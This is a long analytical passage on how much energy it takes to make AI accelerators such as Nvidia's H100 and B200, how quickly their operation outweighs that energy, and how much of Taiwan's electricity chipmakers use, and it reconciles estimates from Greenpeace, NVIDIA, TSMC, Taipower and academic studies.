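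To convert the chip figures to electricity, we can start from TechInsights' *The Hidden Environmental Cost of Advanced AI Chips* (2025), which attributes 59% of the emissions from making the chips in Nvidia's Blackwell, the B200's generation, to purchased energy. For AMD's MI300X, a rival accelerator, the share is 54%. For the grids, Greenpeace gives 0.431 kg per kWh in South Korea, where SK hynix makes the H100's memory, and 0.494 in Taiwan. Using the Blackwell share:

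$$\frac{68 \times 0.59}{0.431} + \frac{42 \times 0.59}{0.494} \approx 143 \text{ kWh}$$

The conversion adds an error of about 20% in either direction, even if the carbon figure is right. Using the 54% share and imec's industry-average grid of 0.509 kg per kWh gives 116 kWh. Using the 72% that imec attributes to electricity for a 3 nm wafer gives 175 kWh. All of these estimates are below Greenpeace's 201 kWh, but Greenpeace's method would give a figure within their range if 80% of the processor dies were usable. The calculation from wafers and the one from a company's carbon accounts are reassuringly close, though both rely partly on imec's model.

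The board's other 54 kg of carbon comes mainly from metal parts and assembly, where some of the energy is fuel. At about 0.5 kg per kWh, this is equivalent to between 60 kWh, if 55% of the carbon comes from energy, and 110 kWh, if all of it does. The host server adds 350 kg per GPU on Jean Zay, or 299 kg for each of Google's v5p accelerators. The same conversion gives between 330 and 700 kWh.

| What the count includes | Running total for one H100, kWh |
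|---|---|
| Processor die | 78 |
| Plus 40 memory dies | 187 |
| Plus 5 base dies | 201 |
| Plus the interposer | 210–230 |
| Plus materials for the wafers | 260–440 |
| Plus board, cooling parts and assembly | 320–550 |
| Plus a share of the host server | 650–1,250 |

The materials row assumes that materials take 25% to nearly 100% as much energy as the fab's electricity, as emissions from imec and TSMC suggest. The total excludes the fab's machines and buildings, and the data centre.

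The server could add even more embodied carbon than the table includes. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EcoServe*, modelled the servers that cloud companies rent out for AI and found that the host accounts for over half of the embodied carbon, mostly because of its memory, storage and main circuit board. They put ordinary server memory at 0.29 kg per gigabyte and flash storage at 0.11 kg. A host with 2 terabytes of memory and 30 terabytes of flash, shared by eight accelerators, would therefore add about 485 kg per accelerator from those parts alone. Halving the storage could save more embodied carbon than there is in an H100.

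### An accelerator with two processor dies

The B200 has two processor dies, each about as large as the H100's, and eight stacks of memory instead of five. With the same wafer figures and yields, making the processors takes 155 kWh and making the memory takes 198 kWh, for a total of 353 kWh.

Greenpeace's own totals imply 388 kWh. Its wafer counts for this model are consistent only with a packaging failure rate of one in ten, rather than one in a hundred, though Greenpeace does not mention the change in the appendix. A higher failure rate is plausible in the first months of a new packaging method, and it adds a lot of energy because each failed package wastes two good processors and 72 good memory and base dies.

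Dividing Greenpeace's electricity totals by its unit counts gives figures for other models too:

| Accelerator | Processor dies, kWh | Memory, kWh | Total, kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 57 | 93 | 149 |
| Nvidia H100 | 78 | 124 | 201 |
| Nvidia H200 | 78 | 148 | 226 |
| AMD MI300X | 123 | 198 | 321 |
| Nvidia B100/B200 | 170 | 218 | 388 |

AMD builds the MI300X from twelve smaller dies. In Greenpeace's model, 89% of its computing dies and 69% of the larger dies beneath them work, compared with 46% of Nvidia's dies. Splitting a processor into small dies is one of the few design choices that clearly save energy in the fab, although the extra packaging step uses some of the energy saved. TechInsights ranks the two accelerators the other way round, with Blackwell's chips emitting about 20% less than the MI300X's. Its figure of just under 20 cm² of silicon in Blackwell cannot include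 every die in the memory stacks, because the two processors alone cover 16 cm².

A carbon footprint NVIDIA published in July 2025 supports an increase of about this size. Each B200 accounts for 284 kg of CO2e, 73% more than an H100. Memory contributes 140 kg of the B200's total and other chips contribute 80 kg. Converting these two amounts as before gives about 290 kWh, roughly twice the H100's 143 kWh. The B200 footprint is probably the latest NVIDIA has published, because its sustainability page still compares these two boards while already advertising the newer Vera processor.

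According to NVIDIA, the B200 is also 2.3 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, and embodied carbon over the product's life falls from 0.66 to 0.50 grams per exaflop (a billion billion operations). Energy per accelerator is rising even though energy per unit of computing is falling, and a fab's electricity use depends on how many accelerators its customers order.

### Greenpeace's totals for 2023, 2024 and 2030

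*Chipping Point* (Katrin W., Summer J. and colleagues, 2025), the Greenpeace report that the appendix accompanies, estimates how much electricity went into making all the leading accelerators from Nvidia and AMD. Greenpeace started from packaging capacity because packaging was the bottleneck. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in September 2023 that the company was short of CoWoS packaging capacity rather than AI chips. TSMC could package about 13,000 wafers a month by the end of 2023 and up to 40,000 by late 2024. Greenpeace applied those rates to the whole of each year, set aside 10% for the company that makes Google's TPUs, and divided the rest among Nvidia's and AMD's models using analysts' sales estimates.

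| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 1.25 million | 4.01 million |
| Processor wafers | 48,000 | 185,000 |
| Memory wafers | 116,000 | 522,000 |
| Wafers for base dies | 14,000 | 65,000 |
| Electricity | 218 GWh | 984 GWh |

In 2024, 376 GWh of this was used in Taiwan, 315 GWh in South Korea and 293 GWh in Japan. The total of 984 GWh is equivalent to an average draw of 112 MW, and is less than 1% of the 131 TWh used in 2023 by the 28 chipmakers Semenova studied. The estimate covers only processors and stacked memory. It leaves out Google's TPUs, other companies' in-house accelerators and everything in the host server.

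The weakest part of Greenpeace's estimate is the number of accelerators. Greenpeace had sales estimates for the H100 but none for the A100 in 2023 or the H200 in 2024, so it assigned them the remaining packaging capacity. The resulting counts depend on an assumption of nine packages per wafer. Greenpeace's own figures for Blackwell, 450,000 units from 32,000 wafers, imply 14 per wafer for a much larger package, although the packaging method is different. Assuming nine makes the counts too low, but Greenpeace also applied the year-end packaging rate to all twelve months, which makes them too high.

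For 2024, the two errors seem to roughly cancel. Morand and colleagues use sales data from the research group Epoch AI. In these data, Nvidia's sales of AI cards rise from about 200,000 in the first quarter of 2022 to more than a million a quarter by the end of 2024. They estimate that making the cards sold in the year to September 2024 emitted 698,000 tonnes of CO2e. At 200 to 225 kg per card, that is 3.1 to 3.5 million cards. Greenpeace counts 3.5 million Nvidia units for calendar 2024.

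The 2023 figure is more doubtful. An estimate in HPCwire, which Greenpeace cites for Nvidia's market share, is that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre GPUs that year, three times as many as Greenpeace counts. Some of those may have been cheaper cards without stacked memory, which need no CoWoS packaging. But if Greenpeace counted too few accelerators in 2023, the rise the following year was smaller than the 351% it reports.

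For 2030, Katrin W. and colleagues project 11.6 to 37.2 terawatt-hours, an average of 1.3 to 4.2 gigawatts. They multiplied a March 2024 forecast of AI-related wafer demand, by the consultancy McKinsey, by today's electricity per wafer:

| 2030 scenario | Processor wafers, TWh | Memory (DRAM) wafers, TWh | Flash storage wafers, TWh | Total, TWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2.4 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 11.6 |
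| Base | 4.9 | 14.1 | 4.1 | 23.1 |
| Ambitious | 7.3 | 21.8 | 8.2 | 37.2 |

Greenpeace's headline is that demand could grow 170-fold from 2023. This compares two different things, because the 2030 figures include flash storage and ordinary server memory, while the 2023 figure leaves both out. Processor wafers appear in both years, and their electricity rises 29-fold to 88-fold. Even that is not a clean comparison, since McKinsey's forecast isn't limited to Nvidia and AMD. (The main report also gives the low forecast for memory as 4.5 million wafers, but the calculation uses 7.1 million.)

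*Chipping Point* supports Greenpeace's campaign, and its choice of the 170-fold figure suits that purpose, but its estimate of energy per accelerator does not look inflated. Apart from the low processor yield, its main simplifications leave energy out. *More than Carbon* fairly criticises the study for relying on secondary data such as industry reports and market analyses, but Nvidia and TSMC have not published the yields and wafer counts that would replace them.

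### Three other assessments

Schneider and colleagues assessed five TPU models using manufacturing data from Google's own supply chain, which outsiders lack, and standard databases for common components. Embodied emissions range from 208 to 585 kg per TPU for the accelerator alone, and from 386 to 1,101 kg when the host and data centre are included. At the same shares and grid intensity as before, the accelerator figures are equivalent to roughly 230 to 690 kWh. Even the lowest accelerator figure, 208 kg, is above Nvidia's 164 kg for an H100. Without the die sizes, outsiders cannot tell whether this is because of larger chips, lower yields or a wider assessment boundary.

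For *More than Carbon*, Falk and colleagues took apart an Nvidia A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, sorted the pieces into groups and measured which elements each group contained. They used the results to calculate 16 kinds of environmental impact. The measurements raised the estimate for the depletion of minerals and metals by 33% but changed the carbon estimate only modestly. This makes sense, because a chemical analysis can show how much copper is in a heat sink, but not how much electricity a fab used to pattern the silicon. A teardown helps estimate embodied energy mainly by showing how much silicon the accelerator contains.

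Morand and colleagues looked for a trend. They collected the specifications of 174 Nvidia workstation cards released between 2013 and 2024, then estimated each card's emissions with a simple formula:

$$\text{kg CO}_2\text{e} = 1.97 \times \text{die area in cm}^2 + 1.84 \times \text{memory in GB} + 33.4$$

The last term covers the board, heat sink and casing. The result rises from around 50 kg per card to around 200 kg over the period. The increase is believable, but the formula uses the same emissions per gigabyte for every year, even though memory makers fit more data on each square centimetre over time. Because memory per card grew by about 30% a year, the formula exaggerates memory's contribution to the trend. It also understates the processor's contribution, because the 1.97 kg figure comes from Intel's 14 nm chips of 2016 and 2017, and newer processes take more energy. Morand and colleagues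 acknowledge both problems and say they lacked the data to fix them.

The reported total for the H100 is 225 kg of CO2e, of which 176 kg is from memory. That memory figure matches a card with 96 GB. For the usual 80 GB, the formula gives a total of 196 kg, 20% above NVIDIA's figure.

### Why the studies disagree about memory

Estimates of memory's share of the emissions or energy from the chips range from about a tenth to more than nine-tenths.

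| Source | Accelerator | Memory's share of processor and memory combined |
|---|---|---|
| *More than Carbon* | A100, 40 GB | about 10% of carbon |
| Greenpeace | H100 | 61% of electricity |
| NVIDIA | H100 | 62% of carbon |
| NVIDIA | B200 | 64% of carbon |
| Morand and colleagues | H100 | 92% of carbon |

Morand and colleagues' formula puts the manufacturing emissions of the 40-gigabyte A100 at 123 kg, close to the 126 kg given by the French environment agency ADEME. But sources disagree about which component accounts for most of the emissions. The formula attributes 74 kg to memory and only 16 kg to the processor, whereas *More than Carbon* attributes 81% of the card's manufacturing emissions to the processor. The two totals are also not independent, because Morand and colleagues took their values for memory silicon and the board from ADEME. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*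 (2026), a study of the French AI lab Kyutai, also uses ADEME's figures for GPUs, so an error in those figures would affect its results too.

One likely cause is that the studies count the dies in each stack differently. Each of the A100's five stacks covers about 1 cm² but contains nine dies. Counting only one die per stack, at ADEME's 3.45 kg per square centimetre of memory silicon, would give about 16 kg, or 13% of ADEME's total for the card. That is close to the share in *More than Carbon*, although the study may have reached it in another way.

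The studies also use very different figures for emissions per gigabyte of memory. NVIDIA's figures work out to 0.85 kg for the H100 and 0.78 kg for the B200, while Morand and colleagues use 1.84 kg. Li and colleagues use only 0.24 to 0.28 kg, which they calculated by dividing emissions per memory wafer by the amount of data that fits on it. Their method seems to leave out the base dies and the stacks that fail. At 0.28 kg per gigabyte, an H100's memory would emit 22 kg. Even if all of that came from Korean electricity, it would correspond to only 52 kWh, less than half of Greenpeace's estimate.

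Gigabytes are a poor measure of the energy needed to make memory. The H200 has 76% more memory than the H100 but only one more stack, so in Greenpeace's model its memory takes only 20% more electricity to make. The number of dies and the share that survive stacking are better guides. Using these, Greenpeace and NVIDIA both estimate that memory accounts for about 60% of the energy or carbon embodied in an H100's chips. If a company doubled its output of accelerators, electricity use would therefore rise more at the memory makers' fabs in South Korea and Japan than at TSMC's in Taiwan.

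## How long must an accelerator run to use as much energy as it took to make?

A busy H100 takes about a week to use as much electricity as fabs used to make its processor and memory. Including materials, the board and a share of the server raises this to roughly three to seven weeks. Accelerators run for years, so manufacturing accounts for only a few percent of their total lifetime energy.

### Days for the chips, weeks for the server

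The calculation is a single division:

$$\text{energy payback time} = \frac{\text{embodied energy (kWh)}}{\text{operating power (kW)}}$$

The term "payback time" comes from solar power, where it means the time a panel needs to generate as much energy as it took to make. After that, the panel produces a surplus. A chip only consumes energy, so by its payback time it has used as much energy in operation as in manufacturing, and the total is twice the manufacturing energy.

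An H100 is rated at 700 watts. A server with eight of them can draw 10.2 kW, or 1,275 watts for each, and cooling and power losses in the data centre add 10 to 20%. Epoch AI therefore puts the peak at about 1,500 watts per H100. It also cites an estimate that GPUs running finished models for users average around 70% of peak power, which would be 1,050 watts. At full power, the 201 kWh used to process the wafers gives:

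$$\frac{201}{1.5} = 134 \text{ hours} \approx 5.6 \text{ days}$$

| What the embodied energy includes | kWh | Days at 1.5 kW | Days at 1.05 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer processing for the processor and memory | 201 | 6 | 8 |
| Plus interposer, materials, board and assembly | 320–550 | 9–15 | 13–22 |
| Plus a share of the host server | 650–1,250 | 18–35 | 26–50 |

Even if counting the energy used to make the fab's machines and buildings and the data centre doubled the highest figure to 2,500 kWh, an accelerator running at average power would use that much in about 100 days.

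Google's TPUs take longer to use as much energy as it took to make them because they draw less power. Schneider and colleagues measured power across Google's whole modern fleet. A v5p accelerator averaged 544 watts including its share of the host, or about 600 watts with cooling. Its manufacturing emissions, converted to energy in the same way as the H100's, correspond to about 970 to 1,290 kWh including the host. At 600 watts, it uses that much energy in 67 to 90 days.

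A rough check against TSMC's total electricity use supports this. TSMC used 24 billion kWh in 2023, an average of 2.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the GPUs TSMC made that year would draw a similar amount, at around 1 kW each. Because much of TSMC's electricity went into other kinds of chip, the GPUs would probably need less than a year of continuous running to use as much electricity as TSMC used to make them, and they will run for several years.

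### The share over a lifetime

Schneider and colleagues assume that a machine lasts six years, while *SCARIF* (2024), a model of the carbon footprint of servers, uses vendors' estimate of four years. Drawing an average of 1.05 kW, an H100 would use about 37,000 kWh in four years and 55,000 kWh in six.

| How the H100 is used | Operating energy, kWh | Embodied share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Six years, busy | 55,000 | 1.2–2.2% |
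| Four years, busy | 37,000 | 1.7–3.3% |
| Four years, idle but switched on half the time | 29,000 | 2.2–4.1% |
| Four years, switched off half the time | 18,000 | 3.4–6.4% |
| One year, busy, then scrapped | 9,000 | 7–12% |

Idle time has a fairly small effect because an idle machine still draws about 60% of its average power, according to Schneider and colleagues. Switching the machine off or scrapping it early matters more, but manufacturing would account for most of the energy only if the owner hardly ever turned the accelerator on.

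### Home computers and phones

Older research on home computers came to the opposite conclusion. Williams (2004) estimated that making a desktop computer with a 17-inch monitor took 7,320 MJ, and that production accounted for 83% of the computer's lifetime energy use. Arizona State University's *Factory is where our computers eat up most energy* (2011) reported a similar finding for laptops.

Teehan and Kandlikar (2012) disagreed. After reviewing the available assessments of desktops, they concluded that use accounts for most of a desktop's energy, with manufacturing "smaller but substantial". The disagreement may come partly from Williams's method, which combined data on individual processes with economic statistics on the energy used by whole industries. This can capture suppliers that a list of processes misses. The H100 estimate relies mostly on data about processes and parts, so it could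 also miss some of the suppliers' energy.

The desktop Williams studied took the equivalent of about 680 kWh to make, at 10.7 MJ of fuel per kWh. That is close to the low estimate for an H100 with its share of the server, but the desktop used far less energy in operation. His percentages imply about 1,500 MJ for running it over its whole life, which is 140 kWh of electricity if the figure includes the fuel burned in power stations, or 420 kWh if it counts only electricity. A busy H100 uses 140 kWh in six days and 420 kWh in 17.

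Phones today are probably closer to the old desktop. Suppose a phone has a 15 watt-hour battery that its owner charges fully every day, and a fifth of the electricity is lost in charging. The phone would use about 7 kWh a year, or 21 kWh in three years. If it contains 1 cm² of advanced processor and 8 cm² of memory and other chips, making those chips would take about 18 kWh, using the wafer figures for the H100 and a yield of 80%. The screen, battery and case would add to that. These are round numbers, not measurements of a particular phone, but manufacturing would still be a large share of the phone's total energy even if they were off by half.

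Averaged over day and night, this phone draws about 0.09 watts per square centimetre of silicon. An H100 contains about 62 cm² of silicon and draws around 8 watts per square centimetre, not counting the rest of the server. That is nearly 90 times as much, because the accelerator's chips run harder and for many more hours.

### A large share of carbon, a small share of energy

Manufacturing can still account for a significant share of an accelerator's carbon footprint. Making one of the Jean Zay supercomputer's H100s and its share of the host server emitted 514 kg of CO2e. If the H100 then used 55,000 kWh over six years on Taiwan's grid, at 0.494 kg per kWh, manufacturing would cause 2% of its lifetime emissions. On the French grid, at 0.052 kg per kWh, the share would be 15%.

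Counting more of the hardware raises manufacturing's share further. *Green500* (2026) assesses Kuma, a cluster of H100s, including its network and storage, and spreads the manufacturing emissions over six years of constant use. This gives 23 grams per GPU-hour, compared with about 40 to 500 grams from electricity, depending on the grid. Manufacturing therefore accounts for 4% to 37% of the combined emissions.

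Buying clean power for a data centre reduces its operating emissions but not those already released in Taiwan and South Korea to make its chips, so manufacturing's share of the total grows. *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* (2025) predicts that most scientific computing centres will eventually emit more through buying hardware than through running it. If an operator's electricity emitted nothing, manufacturing would account for all of its reported emissions, even though its accelerators would still use as much power as before.

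### When replacing a working accelerator saves energy

Payback has a second sense, closer to the solar one. A more efficient accelerator can save enough electricity to cover the energy spent making it, provided it replaces an older one and does the same work. Suppose the new machine takes *E* kWh to make and draws *P* kW, and the old machines need *r* times as much electricity for the same output. Replacing them saves (*r* − 1)*P*, so the break-even time is:

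$$t = \frac{E}{(r-1)P}$$

This is the new machine's payback time divided by *r* − 1. If the new machine is twice as efficient, the two times are equal. The energy used to make the old machines doesn't appear, because scrapping them doesn't recover it.

Google's measurements supply a real example. Its v5e accelerator, from 2023, uses 2.16 kWh for a billion billion operations, and the v6e, from 2024, uses 0.86 kWh, so *r* is 2.5. With its share of the host, a v6e embodies roughly 640 to 900 kWh and draws 0.30 kW:

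$$t = \frac{640 \text{ to } 900}{1.5 \times 0.30} \approx 1{,}400 \text{ to } 2{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

Replacing one-year-old v5e accelerators would therefore save energy after two to three months. Most upgrades take longer. The v5p, also from 2023, uses 1.65 kWh for the same amount of computing, compared with 1.93 kWh for the v4 of 2020. Its break-even time is 13 to 17 months, still well within its life.

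Most published studies of upgrades measure carbon rather than energy, so their results depend on how clean the grid is. According to *Toward Sustainable HPC* (2023), new GPUs offset their manufacturing emissions in less than half a year on a high-carbon grid but take about five years or more on a very clean one. *ReGate* (2025) calculates that chips running a large language model on low-carbon power should be replaced every four years to minimise emissions. On a clean grid, replacing an accelerator can therefore save energy within months but still increase emissions for years.

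Replacing the server along with the accelerator also makes the break-even time much longer. *SCARIF* compares an old server with one Nvidia V100 to a new one with a single A100, which has to run only 62% of the time to do the same work. Making the new server emits 2,542 kg of CO2e, and the emissions it avoids do not offset this within four years. A model that counts only the chips gives manufacturing emissions of about 70 kg and a break-even time of under a year. A server with eight accelerators would spread the emissions from making the rest of the server over more computing, so this example is close to the worst case.

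*CEO-DC* (2025) also points out that disks and even ordinary processors don't always need replacing when the accelerators do. In an example from Li and colleagues, replacing GPUs every three years and hosts every nine emits about 16% less carbon over a decade than replacing both every four years.

The answer also depends on how heavily the owner uses the machine. *CarbonSim* (2026) finds that newer servers may be less efficient than older ones when lightly loaded. *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) measured the power of a small server training an image-recognition model, then modelled six years of upgrades. In Germany, replacing the GPU once cut total emissions by 13% if the original GPU had been busy 90% of the time, but saved nothing if it had been busy 30% of the time. Upgrading the GPU twice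 and buying a whole new server each time raised emissions by 51%, even at 90% use. Better software settings made one GPU four times as efficient.

### TSMC's claim of 11.8 kWh saved

TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report* makes a much broader claim about payback. It states that the company's high-performance computing chips, which include accelerators, save about 11.8 kWh of electricity worldwide for every kWh used to produce them. For all TSMC products, the report puts the ratio at 6.8 and the total savings in 2025 at 188 billion kWh.

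The estimate comes from Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), which has a long-standing relationship with TSMC on this subject. In 2017 TSMC invited the institute to study how electronics save energy. The researchers found that a 1% rise in research spending by Taiwan's electronics industry was associated with a fall of about 0.3% in energy consumption, though this doesn't show that the spending caused the fall.

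ITRI's later method starts with the electricity that electronic products save worldwide. Central News Agency's *Taiwan Semiconductor can contribute to carbon reduction* (2024) describes a version in which these savings reach 3.91 trillion kWh in 2030. ITRI credits 364 billion kWh of this to Taiwan's chip industry and 235 billion to TSMC, based on the value of its chips. It then divides TSMC's amount among product lines according to their growth and share of revenue.

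Dividing the savings by revenue makes the ratio depend on prices. High-performance computing chips brought in 58% of TSMC's revenue in 2025. If ITRI still uses this method, those chips would get credit for about 109 billion kWh of savings, and a ratio of 11.8 would imply that making them took only a third of TSMC's electricity. A rise in the price of AI chips would then improve the ratio even if no chip saved any more energy.

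The baseline is also generous. TSMC's *Sustainability Impact Valuation Report* describes it as "prior-generation technologies or market benchmarks" in uses such as electric vehicles, AI data centres and smart cities. TSMC says that for an earlier version, ITRI drew on research from the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, a nonprofit. *Semiconductor Technologies* (Laitner, Knight and colleagues, 2009), a council study partly funded by the Semiconductor Industry Association, estimated that chips saved the United States 775 billion kWh in 2006.

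Laitner and colleagues compared the real economy of 2006 with an imaginary one of the same size running on the technology of 1976. But an economy without modern chips would have had no web searches or streaming video to power, so it would not simply have done the same things less efficiently. Many of the savings they describe also come from chips that control motors, lighting and power supplies, and these chips have little in common with an accelerator.

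ITRI's estimate of the electricity that TSMC's chips will save in 2030 has also changed, rising from 170 billion kWh in the earlier version to 235 billion in 2024 and 374 billion in the latest.

For an H100, the claimed saving is small compared with the electricity the accelerator uses. Processing the wafers for its processor takes about 78 kWh, so at a ratio of 11.8 the saving would be 920 kWh. The H100 and its share of the server, running at average power, use that much in 37 days. The H100 may use less electricity than an older chip would for the same work, but that is a saving only if someone would otherwise have done the work on the older chip.

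Cheaper computing makes this less likely because people tend to use more of it, which economists call a rebound effect. If a new chip needs 1/*r* as much electricity per calculation, the saving disappears once people run *r* times as many calculations. One of Google's v6e accelerators does the work of 4.7 v5e accelerators, so a data centre that replaced each v5e with a v6e and kept the new chips as busy as the old ones would get 4.7 times as much computing and use 86% more electricity.

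López-Rauhut and colleagues modelled the same choice for their small server. In Poland, where electricity is carbon-intensive, GPU upgrades could cut emissions by 1.2 tonnes over six years if the workload stayed constant and high. If the owner instead kept every new GPU busy 90% of the time, which the study assumed rather than observed, emissions would be 8.9 tonnes higher than with a constant workload. *How Green Can AI Be?* (2024) looked at what developers did and found that the energy used to train AI models kept rising as hardware became more efficient. It calls the rebound effect "prevalent" in AI, though developers might have trained larger models even if chips had improved more slowly.

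## How much of Taiwan's electricity do chip factories take, and has it held them back?

TSMC used about 9% of Taiwan's electricity in 2025. The whole chip industry, including memory, packaging and server assembly, will probably use nearly 18% in 2026. Power has not stopped the industry from growing. TSMC used about 10% more electricity in Taiwan in 2025 than in 2024, and its production ran without interruption. But the grid will be tightest in 2028 and 2029, and clean power is already scarce.

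### TSMC's share

TSMC used 28.77 TWh of electricity worldwide in 2025. Its renewable energy figures show how much of that it used in Taiwan, where 2.94 TWh of renewable power covered 11.4% of its needs:

$$\frac{2.94}{0.114} \approx 25.8 \text{ TWh}$$

We can check this using the company's renewable electricity use, which totaled 5.78 TWh, including 2.84 TWh outside Taiwan. The overseas sites used only renewable electricity, so 2.84 TWh was their total consumption. Subtracting that from the worldwide total leaves 25.9 TWh for Taiwan, an average of almost 3 GW.

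Taipower's *Historical Electricity Generation* reports that the system run by Taipower, Taiwan's state-owned utility, generated 252.4 TWh in 2025. The EIA puts generation in all of Taiwan at 282.4 TWh, apparently for 2024.

| Taiwan's total | TWh | TSMC's share |
|---|---|---|
| National generation (EIA) | 282.4 | 9.1% |
| Supply on Taipower's system, 2025 | 252.4 | 10.2% |
| Taipower's own sales, 2025 | 238.4 | 10.8% |

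The national figure is the best match for TSMC's 25.8 TWh, which includes its renewable purchases. The two smaller totals probably leave out much of the electricity that factories generate for themselves or buy directly from wind and solar companies. Using a 2024 total makes little difference, because consumption fell by only 0.3% in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan raises power demand forecast on AI, chip industry growth*.

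Some reports put TSMC's share at 10% because they divide its worldwide electricity use by Taiwan's total, which gives 10.2% for 2025. Saleem (2026) makes the same mistake for 2024 in *TSMC Consumes 9% Of Taiwan's Electricity*, which counts the company's worldwide use of 25.55 TWh as its use in Taiwan. Without the 2.16 TWh used abroad, TSMC's share that year was about 8.3%. But 10% isn't always an error, since dividing TSMC's use in Taiwan by Taipower's supply gives the same result.

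Taiwan's main grid supplies about 250 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 29 GW. The "250 GW" that people sometimes quote for Taiwan is a unit error. According to Taipower's *台電經營策略*, all the power plants on its system, including private ones, had a combined capacity of 59.84 GW at the end of 2025.

### Forecasts for 2030 and 2035

The many news stories forecasting that chips will take 30% of Taiwan's electricity by 2035 all seem to repeat one estimate. TechNews' *台電估今年半導體用電量 520 億度，2035 年增至 1,100 億度* (2026) traces it to Tseng Wen-sheng, Taipower's chairman, who presented it at a sustainable finance and climate summit hosted by the financial group Cathay. SemiVision Research describes his slides in *Taiwan’s Next Semiconductor Bottleneck Is Not Silicon. It Is Power*, and TrendForce's *AI Demand Drives Semiconductor Electricity Consumption to Double Over Ten Years* (2026) calls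 the estimate an internal Taipower assessment. In October, 鍾 (2026) reported the same peak figures in *半導體2030年電力需求達1070萬瓩 台電公布未來十年布局*.

| Year | Chip industry's electricity, TWh | Share of Taiwan's use | Peak demand, GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 52 | 17.7% | 7.0 |
| 2030 | 80 | 24.3% | 10.7 |
| 2035 | 110 | 30.4% | 14.6 |

The exact shares come from a story by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, *台當局估2030年半導體產業用電佔比近25%* (2026), which also lists what Taipower counted. Making chips is the largest part, followed by memory, advanced packaging and server assembly, so "chip industry" here covers more than fabs.

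Dividing the chip industry's demand by its share of the national total shows that Taipower assumes Taiwan's demand will be 294 TWh in 2026, 329 TWh in 2030 and 362 TWh in 2035. The chip industry would account for 58 of the 68 TWh of growth between 2026 and 2035, or about 85%. In all three years, the industry's average demand is about 85% of its peak, a very steady load, as one would expect from factories that run day and night.

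Forecasts for TSMC alone are easy to confuse with this one. TMTPost's *TSMC Uses About 8% of Taiwan's Power* (2024) reports that Mark Liu, then the company's chairman, told shareholders in June 2024 to expect a share of 11 to 12% by 2030. S&P Global has forecast a share of 24%. Chao, at the Taiwan Climate Action Network, estimates TSMC's use at 40 TWh, which can be converted to a share by dividing it by Taipower's total for 2030.

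| Forecast for 2030 | What it covers | TWh | Share of Taiwan's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's chairman | TSMC | 36–39 | 11–12% |
| Chao | TSMC in Taiwan | 40 | 12% |
| S&P Global | TSMC | 79 | 24% |
| Taipower | The whole chip industry | 80 | 24% |

S&P Global's figure would leave almost nothing for Taiwan's memory makers, packaging plants and other chipmakers. TSMC would also have to triple its electricity use in Taiwan in five years, or grow it by about 25% a year. The forecasts of around 12% are much easier to believe, though their agreement is weaker support than it looks because Chao started from Taipower's forecast. Scaling TSMC's 25.8 TWh by the growth Taipower expects between 2026 and 2030 gives 39.7 TWh.

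Taipower's demand forecast may be too high. Chao argues that official projections could assume strong growth with today's technology and overlook TSMC's plans to save energy, such as its five-year efficiency target for each process. Chao wants TSMC to publish its expected demand with and without those savings. Taipower also has an incentive to forecast high demand, because it is asking the public to accept new power plants and lines.

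However, the government now thinks its recent forecasts were too low. The Ministry of Economic Affairs first expected Taiwan's total demand to grow by 2.8% a year between 2023 and 2033, then cut the rate to 1.7% for the decade to 2034, according to an article in the Taipei Times. In June 2026 it raised the rate to 2.5%, and two months later the minister said he would consider raising it again (Taipei Times, 2026). After ten years, growth of 2.5% a year instead of 1.7% would add about 28 TWh to annual demand, slightly more than TSMC now uses in Taiwan. Utilities need more than two or three years to build for a change of that size.

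### Imported gas and thin evenings

Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy, according to Taipower's *落實能源轉型*. Thermal plants generated 81.3% of the electricity on Taipower's system in 2025, and renewables 12.7%. Nuclear power supplied 4.7% in 2024 but only 1.2% in 2025, because its output had fallen to zero by June. That month, gas supplied about 53% of the system's electricity and coal 29%, according to monthly data in Taipower's *淨發購電量*.

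Nuclear power may return. Early in 2026 Taipower announced that by the end of March it would send the nuclear regulator a plan to restart the Maanshan plant, and it hired Westinghouse, the plant's original designer, to help with the safety inspections. The two reactors could generate about 15 TWh a year, over half of what Taipower expects the chip industry to add to demand between 2026 and 2030. But the ministry left them out of its supply plan because there was no date for a restart.

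The plan relies on gas instead. Eco-Business reports that Taiwan intends to add 25.98 GW of thermal capacity by 2035, including 4.2 GW that does not yet have a site. The chip industry's peak demand is expected to grow by 7.6 GW between 2026 and 2035. The new capacity exceeds that growth, but TrendForce points out that the total doesn't subtract old plants that close. The previous year's plan would have added a net 12.22 GW of gas by 2034.

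The bigger worry is whether new power plants will open on time. The ministry expects the reserve margin at night to fall to 7.1% in 2029, then recover to more than 20% from 2031 as new plants open. SemiVision Research gives 8.0% for 2028. Taipower aims for 15%, and managed 11% at night in 2024. A margin of 7.1% still means around 3 GW of spare capacity, which SemiVision Research compares to two and a half large gas-fired units. But the chip industry's peak demand grows by that much in only about three years, so a long delay at several of the new plants could use up most of the margin.

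Solar power has moved the problem to the evening. Solar panels produce a lot of electricity in the daytime. But demand is still high when the sun sets, and gas plants, hydropower and batteries have to replace the lost output quickly (李, 2026, *AI算力推高台灣用電量，十年年均成長2.5％、燃氣新增26GW、電力持續吃緊*). Fabs make this harder than offices would because they need as much power at nine in the evening as at noon.

Accounts differ on how close Taiwan came to a power shortage in 2025. *Taiwan says 2025 power supply stayed ample as demand eased* (Chuang, 2026) reports the ministry's statement that reserves stayed above 6% all year and above 10% on 342 days. The Taipei Times article describes breakdowns at power plants in Kaohsiung and near Taipei that cut the margin to as little as 4% in September, from an expected 14%. The accounts may both be correct if the 4% was a momentary low and the ministry's figures are daily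 values. Either way, a few faults removed most of the spare capacity, and the margin forecast for 2029 is lower even before any faults.

New gas plants would not protect the fabs if fuel deliveries were interrupted, so the government is keeping some retired units as backup. 三立新聞網's *台灣供電無虞到2035年？* (2026) links this decision to the risk of conflict in the Middle East. Old coal units would help more than old gas units if tankers stopped arriving, but neither would replace the half of Taiwan's electricity that now comes from gas.

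### What a voltage dip does to a wafer

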